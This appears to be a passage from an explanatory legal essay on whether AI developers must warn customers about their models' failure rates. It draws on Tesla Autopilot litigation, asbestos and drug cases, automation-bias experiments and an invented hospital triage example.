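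Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that it is "nonsensical" to hold manufacturers liable for not warning of obvious risks, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

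Tesla's strongest point is that McGee ignored the warnings it did give him, which bears on whether better warnings would have prevented the crash. Its argument that the danger was obvious would help an AI developer much less, because a driver can tell that his eyes are off the road, but a nurse can't tell from a ranking that the model misread the photograph. All three customers in the example had also seen the 94% figure, so their developer couldn't argue that nobody relied on its marketing.

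### Three texts for the same model

Suppose the developer in the example had written to the police force. The table compares three possible messages by the standards that Bloom applied. Florida's rules don't bind other states, but they are a reasonable guide to what a court would look for.

| Text | What the police force learns | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can make mistakes. Check important results." | Nothing that isn't true of every model | Poorly: it names no particular danger and no consequence |
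| "Customers may not use the model to identify suspects without human review." | What the contract forbids, but not why | Poorly: it is an instruction, and the developer knows that the tool exists to identify suspects |
| "In our tests the model was wrong on 30 of every 100 dark images and about 5 of every 100 others. It was also wrong on 52 of 200 pictures in a small trial on people from populations scarce in its training data. Do not use it to name suspects from night footage. A wrong name can lead to the arrest of an innocent person." | How often the model fails, in which conditions, and what could follow | Well, if it reaches the people who choose and use the tool |

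Real developers have used language close to the two weaker texts. OpenAI has long printed "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" beneath its chat box. In its usage policies of October 2025, it forbade "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed medicine, law enforcement and national security among those areas. That ban is more informative than the general disclaimer, because a customer can infer that OpenAI sees some danger in those fields. But a hospital can't learn from it how often the model is wrong or which results its reviewers should distrust. It would learn even less from a disclaimer of warranty, which is meant to limit what the buyer can claim under the contract.

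A ban is weakest as a warning when the developer itself ignores it. A developer that forbids using its model to identify suspects, but then supplies the model for a tool that does this, is in much the same position as Tesla, which restricted automatic steering in its manual but let drivers exceed those restrictions on the road.

The third text could fail too. Customers need to know what "dark" means, preferably as a brightness level that their own software can measure. The developer would also have to send the text to the integrator and the police force, rather than just list it on a web page among forty other limitations. If the developer's sales staff kept quoting 94% to police forces, a jury could find that the marketing had nullified the warning.

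### System cards as evidence

Many developers publish their test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, limits and risks. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* describes how both sides use these reports in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents cite OpenAI's documents as evidence that the company knew about the risk, while OpenAI cites them as evidence that it tested the model and added safeguards. In its answer to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company said that "GPT-4o passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard".

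A system card is better evidence of what a developer knew than of whether it took care. A developer that has published a weakness can't later deny knowing about it, and Business Law Today warns that a company with no record of acting on that weakness risks a failure-to-warn claim. A good score shows only that the model passed the developer's chosen tests under its chosen conditions. If the developer in the example had published a card with only the 94% figure, the card would prove that it had run the test. The patient's lawyers could then get the breakdown by lighting through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

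Cards can also shift responsibility from developers to the companies that build on their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, showed that the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor at avoiding disallowed output when a prompt contained an image. OpenAI described the differences as minor and not statistically significant. Business Law Today suggests that a company that built a companion app on GPT-5.5 might still face the argument that it should have known the model was unsuitable. That argument helps developers, because under § 388 a supplier need not warn people whom it can reasonably expect to realise the danger.

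The argument is strongest when the integrator has technical staff and the system card states the limitation plainly. It is much weaker when applied to the nurse, who has probably never heard of a system card. A developer whose only warning is a system card is in a worse position than Tesla, because Tesla's manual was inside the car.

### When a warning is not enough

Even an excellent warning doesn't excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. Under another official comment to § 2, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of its product should do so rather than leave a significant risk in place and warn people about it. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* similarly argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot where the crash happened.

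The fix for the triage tool is even simpler. Software can measure a photograph's brightness, so the tool could withhold a ranking when the picture is dark and prompt the nurse to take another. If adding this check costs little, the patient has a good design claim even if the developer sent the hospital every figure in its file. She might also bring the claim against the integrator, which controls the screen the nurse sees.

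Sometimes neither a warning nor a redesign is enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to not selling the product at all. The court was writing about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. A model unfit for one job is usually fit for others, so the equivalent for a developer would be to refuse to supply it for that job.

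### Failures found after the sale

Suppose the developer had discovered the problem with dark images a year after the hospital bought its tool. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

1. the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk;
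3. it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state recognises this duty. Where it exists, manufacturers often escape it because they can't trace the buyers of old products, such as a twenty-year-old lathe. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet has an account for every direct customer and can quickly write to all of them. It may not know which hospitals use an integrator's tool, but it can ask the integrator to pass the warning on. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download has no customer list and may be able to do no more than post a notice on the download page.

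An update can make a model better on average but worse for a particular customer. Suppose it raises the model's overall accuracy from 94% to 95% but lowers its accuracy on dark images from 70% to 60%. The developer will want to advertise the improvement. But a customer for whom six in ten images are dark will get about 25 errors per 100 images instead of 20. If the developer replaces the old version automatically, the customer may not know that anything has changed.

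A plaintiff might not need § 10 in that case. She could argue that the developer supplied a new product on the day of the update, or that it supplies the model again with every request. Either way, the ordinary duty to warn would apply to what the developer knows today. No plaintiff appears to have won on that theory, but it fits software that a company runs on its own computers better than the idea of a single sale does. Business Law Today similarly advises developers to treat updates to system cards as a compliance obligation, because an outdated card suggests that the company has stopped paying attention.

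Section 11 of the Restatement (Third) makes a seller liable for not recalling a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A developer that discovers a failure may therefore have to tell its existing customers without having to withdraw the model.

### Does liability discourage testing?

Nobody followed up the trial on 200 pictures, and the developer may have had a legal reason not to. A larger test would probably have confirmed the problem, and the developer would then have had to fix it, disclose it or risk a jury seeing the results. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law generally gives companies an incentive not to study their products' risks. Evidence of a risk helps injured people prove both that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew about the risk, which can bring punitive damages.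 He draws on older scholarship about makers of toxic chemicals, who had similar reasons not to study them.

He thinks the problem is worse for AI. Regulators can demand tests or reports from drug makers and car makers, but in his account AI developers face no comparable regime. The companies that build the most advanced models also hold much of the expertise and information needed to study them, so if those companies prefer not to know, there may be nobody else to find out.

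Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would at most partly remove a company's incentive to stay ignorant of its model's dangers. A company that has to pay whether or not it was careless gains less from ignorance, but proof that it knew about a danger would still increase punitive damages. The company would also have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model causes harm, since a plaintiff with that evidence would no longer have to prove carelessness as well. Strict liability for a missing warning still depends on which risks the seller could foresee, so knowledge remains relevant.

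Gabriel Weil is more optimistic about liability. He was answering a Lawfare article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors treated tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives. Weil argues that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly. A developer that expects to pay for its model's errors has a reason to look for them, because it can't prevent what it hasn't found. But this works only if injured people can prove their cases without the developer's help, and a man whom the police wrongly arrest may never learn that a model suggested his name.

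Under a duty to test, a court can charge the developer with knowledge of whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so ignorance is no defence. But it is hard to prove what a test that nobody ran would have shown. For a toxic chemical, that can take years of medical research. For a model, the plaintiff's expert may be able to photograph a hundred people in a dim room and count the errors in a day, if the developer still has the same version and the court orders access to it. This makes a duty to test more practical for AI than for most products, at least where the failure is easy to measure. It helps less with rare failures, which might not appear in a million tries.

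The incentive to stay ignorant also has limits. OpenAI relies on its testing record to defend itself in *Raine*, and a company with no such record would have little to show a jury. Eight months after that suit began, OpenAI published a system card in which GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on some safety tests. Still, readers can't tell from published results which tests a developer decided not to run.

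Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add penalties for developers that lose a tort suit after failing to look for the harm, disclose it, or employ independent investigators. Directors and officers might be personally liable for catastrophic harms. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but most would apply only after someone had been hurt and won in court. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks and should also give independent parties the power to check that work before anyone is harmed.

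## Would a warning have prevented the harm?

A patient who sues the developer must prove that it should have warned the hospital and didn't. She must also prove that an adequate warning would have changed what someone did, and that this change would have prevented her injury.

Robert Castorina smoked heavily for 50 years and died of lung cancer, which his family blamed on asbestos, some of it associated with Burnham boilers. In *Castorina v A.C. & S.* (2017), a trial judge in the Supreme Court, New York County, heard all the evidence and dismissed the claim against Burnham because nothing showed that Castorina would have heeded a warning about asbestos. He had admitted that he never paid attention to the warnings on cigarette packets. The judge noted that in New York, a bare statement from the injured person, a relative, a coworker or a friend is enough to show that the person would have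 heeded a warning.

### The heeding presumption

Courts in some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove it unless the defendant offers evidence that they wouldn't have. JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey* lists sixteen states that expressly recognise this "heeding presumption", some only in limited circumstances.

The presumption grew out of an official comment to § 402A of the Second Restatement, which provides that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". The comment protects sellers who warn, and many courts reasoned that plaintiffs should have the benefit of the same assumption when a seller doesn't. Bexis (2015), who writes for defence lawyers, calls this a false equivalence, because a seller that warned adequately wins on that ground and never needs a presumption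 about causation.

The better argument for the presumption is that a seller shouldn't benefit from failing to warn. Nobody can observe how a person would have reacted to a warning that was never given, and the seller caused that gap in the evidence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, made a related point in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999). If an act is wrongful because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, the defendant should have to explain why this case is an exception.

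In *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2009), the Nevada Supreme Court rejected the presumption that a plaintiff would have heeded an adequate warning. Pamela Rivera had started smoking in 1969, when cigarette labels warned only of general health risks, and her husband had only speculative evidence that a more specific warning would have stopped her. The court held that he had to prove causation. It also doubted that people generally heed warnings, quoting a Montana decision that they "often go unread or, where read, ignored". Courts in Connecticut and Mississippi have also declined to adopt the presumption. New York law is unsettled. Several federal judges have said that the state recognises the presumption, but the judge in *Castorina* could find no clear state authority for it.

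A defendant usually rebuts the presumption with evidence of the injured person's habits, such as Castorina's indifference to cigarette warnings. His family replied that ignoring cigarette warnings doesn't show that someone would ignore a warning about asbestos, which seems right. Some courts apply the presumption only when the plaintiff has died or cannot testify, since other plaintiffs can testify about what they would have done.

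### The hospital case, both ways

In the invented example, a triage tool ranked a patient as not urgent from a dim photograph, and she lost her leg. A warning might have led the nurse to take a second picture in good light. The model is wrong on 30 of every 100 dark images and about 5 of every 100 others. Even if the model would also get those 5 wrong in the dark, better light would correct about 25 of the 30 errors. If doctors could still have saved the leg, the patient can therefore show that a second picture would probably have helped her. The parties will then dispute whether a warning would have led anyone to take one.

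**With the presumption**, the court assumes that the hospital and its nurse would have acted on the warning, and the developer has to prove otherwise. The developer might be able to do this with the tool's logs. Suppose the tool already displayed "Make sure the photograph is clear", and the logs show that night staff dismissed the message within a second 95 times out of 100. A boiler maker has no such record of its customers' habits. The patient would answer that the message gave staff no reason to care about light, whereas a notice of a 30% error rate would have.

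Without the presumption, the patient needs a witness to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Her own testimony carries little weight because she didn't decide how to use the tool. The nurse might testify that she would have retaken the picture if warned, or the purchasing manager might testify that the hospital would have bought a different tool. A jury may discount their testimony because both have a motive to shift blame to the developer. If the nurse admits that she had forty patients that night and read nothing on the screen, the claim probably depends on the manager.

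Prescription drug cases also raise the question of whose behaviour matters. In states where the drug maker has to warn only the doctor, the claim fails if the doctor would have prescribed the same treatment anyway, according to Winston & Strawn's *The Heeding Presumption's Evolving Role in Pharma Suits*. But California's Supreme Court held in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024) that the patient's own likely refusal can be enough even then.

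### How people treat wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

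A model's errors can mislead physicians even after far more preparation than any on-screen notice can give. In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower than the group given error-free suggestions.

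Citations that look solid can make a model's errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then let them reconsider after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the result varied with how the physician rated the sources. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the model, and in only 8 of the 23 where they judged at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, the researchers had asked them to check each source, which most busy clinicians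 wouldn't do unprompted.

Some groups are less easily misled. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer against wrong AI advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%), but they adopted correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it would have helped them. They resisted the errors mainly by ignoring the AI's advice, which a hospital that has paid for the tool will not want.

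### Does telling people help?

The generic disclaimer made little difference in its most direct test. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always contradicted their diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent display of the notice that OpenAI prints beneath its chat box. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

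A developer would be unwise to rest its whole causation defence on this trial. The students took the advice so rarely that a warning could hardly have made them take it less. The results are also compatible with the warning having halved or doubled the odds of a change. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the trial measured whether students took the advice but could not show whether the warning prevented mistakes.

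Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings can work. Their volunteers, who were not clinicians, classified pictures of invented tissue samples by colour with help from a simulated AI that always got one type of sample wrong. In the first experiment, 175 students were told different things about the same system:

| What the students read | Error rate on the samples the AI got wrong |
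|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% |

The first and last rows would help a plaintiff in a civil case, who has to show only that a warning would more likely than not have made the difference. Telling students about the errors prevented 16 of every 29 mistakes, just over half. These figures are too weak to prove the point alone, because the gap between those two groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted trials, and the difference between the "80% correct" and "20% wrong" groups was not significant in that half. Still, the figures suggest that a customer who has seen only "94% accurate" may be less careful than one who has read "wrong 6 times in 100".

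In a second experiment, with 198 people, Vicente and Matute found that even a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" reduced errors. The most likely reason this result differs from the medical students' trial is that these volunteers could see the right answer by comparing the two colours. A nurse with the patient in front of her can also partly check a ranking, but a police officer looking at a blurred face often can't check the AI's answer. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people whom the AI assisted still made more errors than people who worked alone.

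The evidence is mixed on whether warnings tied to a particular answer work better than general ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 people to receive plain language-model advice, the same advice with a standing reminder to verify it, advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, or advice that left the reader to work out the answer. They solved logic puzzles and estimated the number of beans in a jar. On the puzzles, only the standing reminder significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad. Highlighting made people better at resisting wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often. None of the three changes to the plain advice helped with the bean estimates. One difficulty is that the highlighting reflected the model's confidence in each word rather than the chance that the answer was right.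 Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

The most promising kind of warning describes where a system tends to fail. A research review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though the review calls the evidence limited. Similarly, in a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, until the researchers revealed how poor it was. A notice that a model is wrong on 30 of every 100 dark images is a warning of this kind, so a developer can't defeat the patient's claim just by citing the trial of the generic disclaimer.

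### The vanishing disclaimer

Meanwhile, AI models have been giving fewer warnings of the weak, general kind. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, running each three times. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Suggesting a doctor's visit didn't count on its own.

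The share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions included a disclaimer, although mistakes in such answers can be fatal.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images given disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attached disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

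The researchers used the models through the developers' APIs, so they would not have counted a fixed warning beneath a chat box. An integrator's product also lacks that warning unless the integrator adds it. Nobody appears to have published the same count for 2026 models.

O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who says that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice: "It's increasing the usage." A plaintiff who could prove that a company dropped its disclaimers to increase usage would have good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps a case for punitive damages. She would still struggle to prove causation, because omitting "I am not a doctor" caused no harm if the words would have changed nothing.

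### From a missing warning to a bad design

If a developer wins on causation by proving that users ignore warnings, the plaintiff can use that evidence to argue that the developer should have built a safer product. If a nurse would follow a wrong ranking despite any on-screen warning, the developer can't rely on a warning to address the danger. The court in *Rivera* rejected the heeding presumption partly because it feared that the presumption would encourage manufacturers to rely on warnings. It insisted that they must make reasonably safe products "no matter what instructions are given in the warning". That fits the Third Restatement's preference for safer design.

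The patient still has to identify a reasonable alternative. A brightness check that withholds rankings of dark photographs is a good candidate, but withholding advice can also cause harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) tested a similar idea on 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about hospital patients described in writing. Hiding the AI's potentially harmful predictions, and telling clinicians they were hidden, partly offset the damage from inaccurate AI. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. A developer could cite that result against the patient's proposed design. The patient could reply that her version asks the nurse for a better picture and then gives a ranking.

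Some model failures cannot be detected by software. If a model misreads a rare skin condition and no software can detect the error, the patient may have no workable claim that the model was defectively designed. If nurses ignore notices, she may also have no claim that the developer should have warned the nurse.

She may still be able to argue that a warning to the hospital would have prevented the harm. The experiments described here all tested people who already had the advice in front of them. None tested an institution deciding whether to buy a tool, with weeks to read an error table and staff whose job is to compare products. A hospital that knew about the tool's problem with dark images could have refused it, kept it off the night shift or bought better lamps, without relying on a tired nurse to read a screen. The hospital's purchasing records may show whether it has turned down other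 products for similar faults.

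## Does the duty end when the buyer is an expert?

The company that built the hospital's triage tool employs engineers, and the army has staff who could have tested the model. If the model's errors hurt someone, the developer will argue that it didn't have to warn such experts. Lawyers often treat three versions of this argument as one. Justice Carol Corrigan called the terminology "notoriously confusing" in a footnote to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

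- **Sophisticated user.** The person using the product already knew of the danger, or should have known.
- **Sophisticated purchaser.** The supplier warned an expert buyer, or sold to one that already knew of the danger, and relied on that buyer to warn the people who would use the product. California courts call the buyer a "sophisticated intermediary".
- **Component supplier.** The supplier sold only a part or a raw material, and the danger came from what the buyer did with it.

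In the triage case, the developer could argue that the nurse already knew about the problem with dark photographs, that the developer relied on the integrator to tell her, or that the model was sound when sold and the integrator misused it. Each argument depends on different evidence, so one may succeed even if the others fail.

### A danger the user already knows

William Keith Johnson repaired large air conditioners. When he heated pipes containing traces of a refrigerant called R-22, it gave off phosgene, a poisonous gas. He blamed the gas for his lung disease and sued American Standard, which had made one of the machines, for failing to warn him.

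The California Supreme Court ruled against Johnson in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). Air-conditioning technicians had generally known about phosgene since as early as 1931. Johnson had passed a five-part exam for the highest federal certification in his trade, and from 1997 he received a safety sheet every time he bought R-22. He said he had read the sheet but hadn't understood that he shouldn't heat the refrigerant. The court held that this made no difference, because a manufacturer need not warn trained users of a danger that their trade generally knows about. Manufacturers can't find out which technicians have forgotten their training, and people who read too many warnings about familiar dangers may start to ignore all warnings.

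California applies this defence to both negligence and strict liability. The California Supreme Court acknowledged that federal courts in Michigan and New Jersey have refused to apply it to strict liability.

The defence suits AI models badly. Technicians had about seventy years to learn about phosgene before Johnson's 2002 repair job, whereas a hospital may use a model for only a few months before the developer replaces it. No nursing exam covers how this model reads dark photographs, and nobody outside the developer has seen the test result. But the court in *Johnson* measured the trade's knowledge at the time of the injury, not at the time of sale, so the developer's defence would become stronger if the problem became common knowledge among nurses while the hospital was using the tool.

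### Relying on the buyer to pass the warning on

Even if the integrator's engineers know about a danger, the nurse may not. An official comment to § 388, known as comment n, covers when a supplier may leave it to the buyer to tell her. It has no fixed rule. As the California Supreme Court explains the comment, a court weighs several things:

- how serious the harm could be, and how likely it is;
- how reliable the buyer is, judging by its reputation, what it knows about the danger, and whether passing on the warning would cost it sales;
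- the purpose for which the supplier provides the product;
- how hard it would be for the supplier to warn users directly.

The Third Restatement has essentially the same test. Courts apply a related rule to doctors who prescribe drugs and medical devices.

In the California case *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), a supplier's ski bindings didn't work properly with certain untreated plastic boots. Salomon told a ski rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat the boots, but it did not warn individual skiers. After a skier fell and the bindings failed to release, the court held that Salomon had met its duty to warn, because the company had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to protect them.

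An AI developer could do much the same by telling the integrator how to detect dark photographs and make the tool reject them. That would protect patients who never hear of the model, but the developer in the example told the integrator nothing.

*Webb* shows how hard the defence is for a supplier that gives no warning. During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Johns-Manville pipes that left a dusty residue and carried no warning. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge then overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it didn't need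 to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos.

The California Supreme Court held that the judge should have let the verdict stand. To use the defence, a supplier has to prove two things:

1. it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that this expert buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger;
2. it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

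Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was harmful. It had its own research department and mine, but the mine produced chrysotile, a less dangerous form. No evidence showed that Johns-Manville knew how much worse crocidolite was, and there was evidence that at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types.

The record also contained no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The court accepted that a supplier could prove reliance indirectly, from the two companies' dealings, but Special Electric hadn't offered even that kind of evidence. A developer would therefore want a contract that requires the integrator to show users the error rates, or at least emails in which the developer asks the integrator how it will do so.

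The developer's reliance on the integrator must also be reasonable. An integrator that tells hospitals its tool is wrong on 30 of every 100 dark photographs may lose sales, so it has a motive to keep quiet. If the developer sends the integrator the figures and then sees it still promising 94% in a brochure, the developer can't reasonably assume that hospitals know about the problem.

A developer that sells its model through an interface can warn users directly more easily than Special Electric could. The integrator's software sends each photograph to the developer's servers and receives an answer, so the developer could attach a notice to every answer about a dark image. The integrator's software might discard the notice before the nurse sees it, but asbestos suppliers had no similar way to send a warning once the fibres were inside a pipe.

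In a partial dissent in *Webb*, Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed that the verdict should stand but objected to letting a supplier say nothing because an expert buyer should have known of the danger. She would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, since a warning to a direct buyer need only be a few words in the contract or on the package. Justice Ming Chin, who had written the opinion in *Johnson*, joined her. Her rule would suit AI well, because a developer can email its direct customers at almost no cost.

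*Webb* is a California case about a raw material. But the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) that the holding could apply to many types of component supplier.

### Selling only a component

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) limits the liability of companies that supply parts for other companies' products. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product and that integration created the defect that caused the harm. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted § 5 as an accurate statement of that state's law in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

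Developers' best argument comes from an official comment to § 5. Under that comment, when an expert buyer builds a part into something else, the supplier need not warn that the part is "unsuited for the special purpose to which the buyer puts it". That phrase is very close to the definition of unfitness, so the comment, read literally, would mean that a developer never has to tell an expert integrator that its model is unfit for triage.

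Courts have reasons not to read the comment so broadly. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, a law firm's guide, says the same comment allows for a duty to warn where there is a "tremendous imbalance" between what the supplier and the buyer know about a part's risks. A missing warning can also make the part defective. *Suppliers of Component Parts and Raw Materials* (2002), a law review article, finds that courts have been reluctant to hold these suppliers liable, but gives an exception. The maker of a multi-purpose push-button switch could be liable for not telling a buyer that metallic dust from the buyer's machine could make the button stick. Dark photographs are a similar problem for the model, because they are an ordinary working condition in which it fails.

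In *Garcia*, the suit over the Character A.I. app, the court allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the complaint alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's design and gave Character Technologies access to infrastructure essential to running it. If those allegations are true, Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

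If providing infrastructure were enough, every developer that runs a model for an integrator would be participating. That probably stretches *Garcia* too far, since Google allegedly did much more. A developer that sells identical access to thousands of businesses can reasonably say it has no part in what they build, but that would be much harder to say if its engineers had spent a month adapting the model for triage.

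#### Raw materials sold in bulk

California courts have a narrower version of the component rule for raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), women sued over silicone in their breast implants. The court held that the silicone supplier had no duty to warn them, even though it knew what the implant manufacturer was making. As the California Supreme Court summarises the decision, a supplier owes consumers no duty of care if four conditions all hold:

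1. the material isn't inherently dangerous;
2. the supplier sells it in bulk to an expert buyer;
3. the buyer substantially changes it;
4. the supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product.

A developer might satisfy most of these conditions, if a court would treat a model as a raw material at all. The third is hard to meet when the integrator has only written instructions for the model and built an interface around it, because the model itself is unchanged. The rule fits better if the integrator has retrained the model for triage.

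#### Dangers that the buyer adds

Before *DeVries*, the case about asbestos on Navy ships, some lower courts required manufacturers to warn about any dangerous addition they could foresee, while others never required them to warn about parts they hadn't supplied. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that, in maritime cases, a manufacturer must warn about a dangerous part only if its product needs that part. A product counts as needing the part if the manufacturer tells the buyer to add it, if the original part will have to be replaced with a similar one, or if the product would be useless without it.

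Suppose the company behind the police tool connects the model to a collection of arrest photographs, some labelled with the wrong names. A general-purpose model works without that collection, so under the *DeVries* approach the developer wouldn't have to warn about the bad labels. The developer might have to warn if it told the company in the setup guide to use that collection and had reason to know about the labels.

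The dark-image problem is different because it was in the model when the developer supplied it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in *DeVries* with two other justices, wanted manufacturers to warn only about their own products. In his example, the seller of a butcher's knife should warn about knives but not about undercooked meat. Even this narrower rule would require the developer to warn about its own model's failures. Almost any product is safe until somebody uses it in the wrong conditions, which weakens any argument by the developer that the hospital added the danger by taking dark photographs.

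### Whose knowledge counts?

All three defences depend partly on what the buyer knew, and in the example only the developer has the dark-image file. *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues more broadly that users of generative AI usually can't find out why a model produced a particular output, so if anyone can prevent harm from foreseeable uses, it is probably the developer.

An older truck case, which the California Supreme Court discusses in *Johnson*, offers a useful distinction between obvious and hidden dangers. International Harvester sold a packaging company a truck consisting of only an engine, cab and chassis, and the company added a refrigeration unit. A driver died when the truck crashed and caught fire. The appeal court remarked that such a buyer doesn't need to be told that gasoline ignites, and noted that the truck had no feature that the manufacturer knew about and the buyer couldn't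 readily observe. An undisclosed 30% error rate in an AI model is such a feature.

An expert buyer can know of a general danger without knowing how large it is in a particular product. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but experts at the *Webb* trial put crocidolite's risk at anywhere from five times to several hundred times that of chrysotile, which a buyer could not have learned from knowing about asbestos in general. Similarly, the developer might argue that any engineer knows image models do worse in the dark, but this model is wrong about six times as often on dark images as on others. A hospital that expected it to be slightly worse at night might sensibly use it, but might decide against it if it knew the real figure.

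#### Buyers that run their own tests

The developer's best argument is that large buyers can test the model themselves. The army's engineers could photograph 200 vehicles at dusk and count the model's errors, probably within a few days. The army also keeps its flight plans secret, so the developer can't run the most relevant test. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and document its known risks, and that the customer test its adapted version in the conditions where it will be used. If a buyer could skip its own tests and then blame the developer, it would have less reason to run them.

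This is a good reason to expect buyers to test, but it does little to justify letting developers keep quiet. In *Johnson*, "should have known" meant what the trade already knew. To excuse the developer, a court would have to extend it to what a buyer could have discovered by experiment. The 94% figure also gives the army's engineers less reason to look for problems. And if 500 customers each need a week to rediscover the problem, one email from the developer could save 500 weeks of work.

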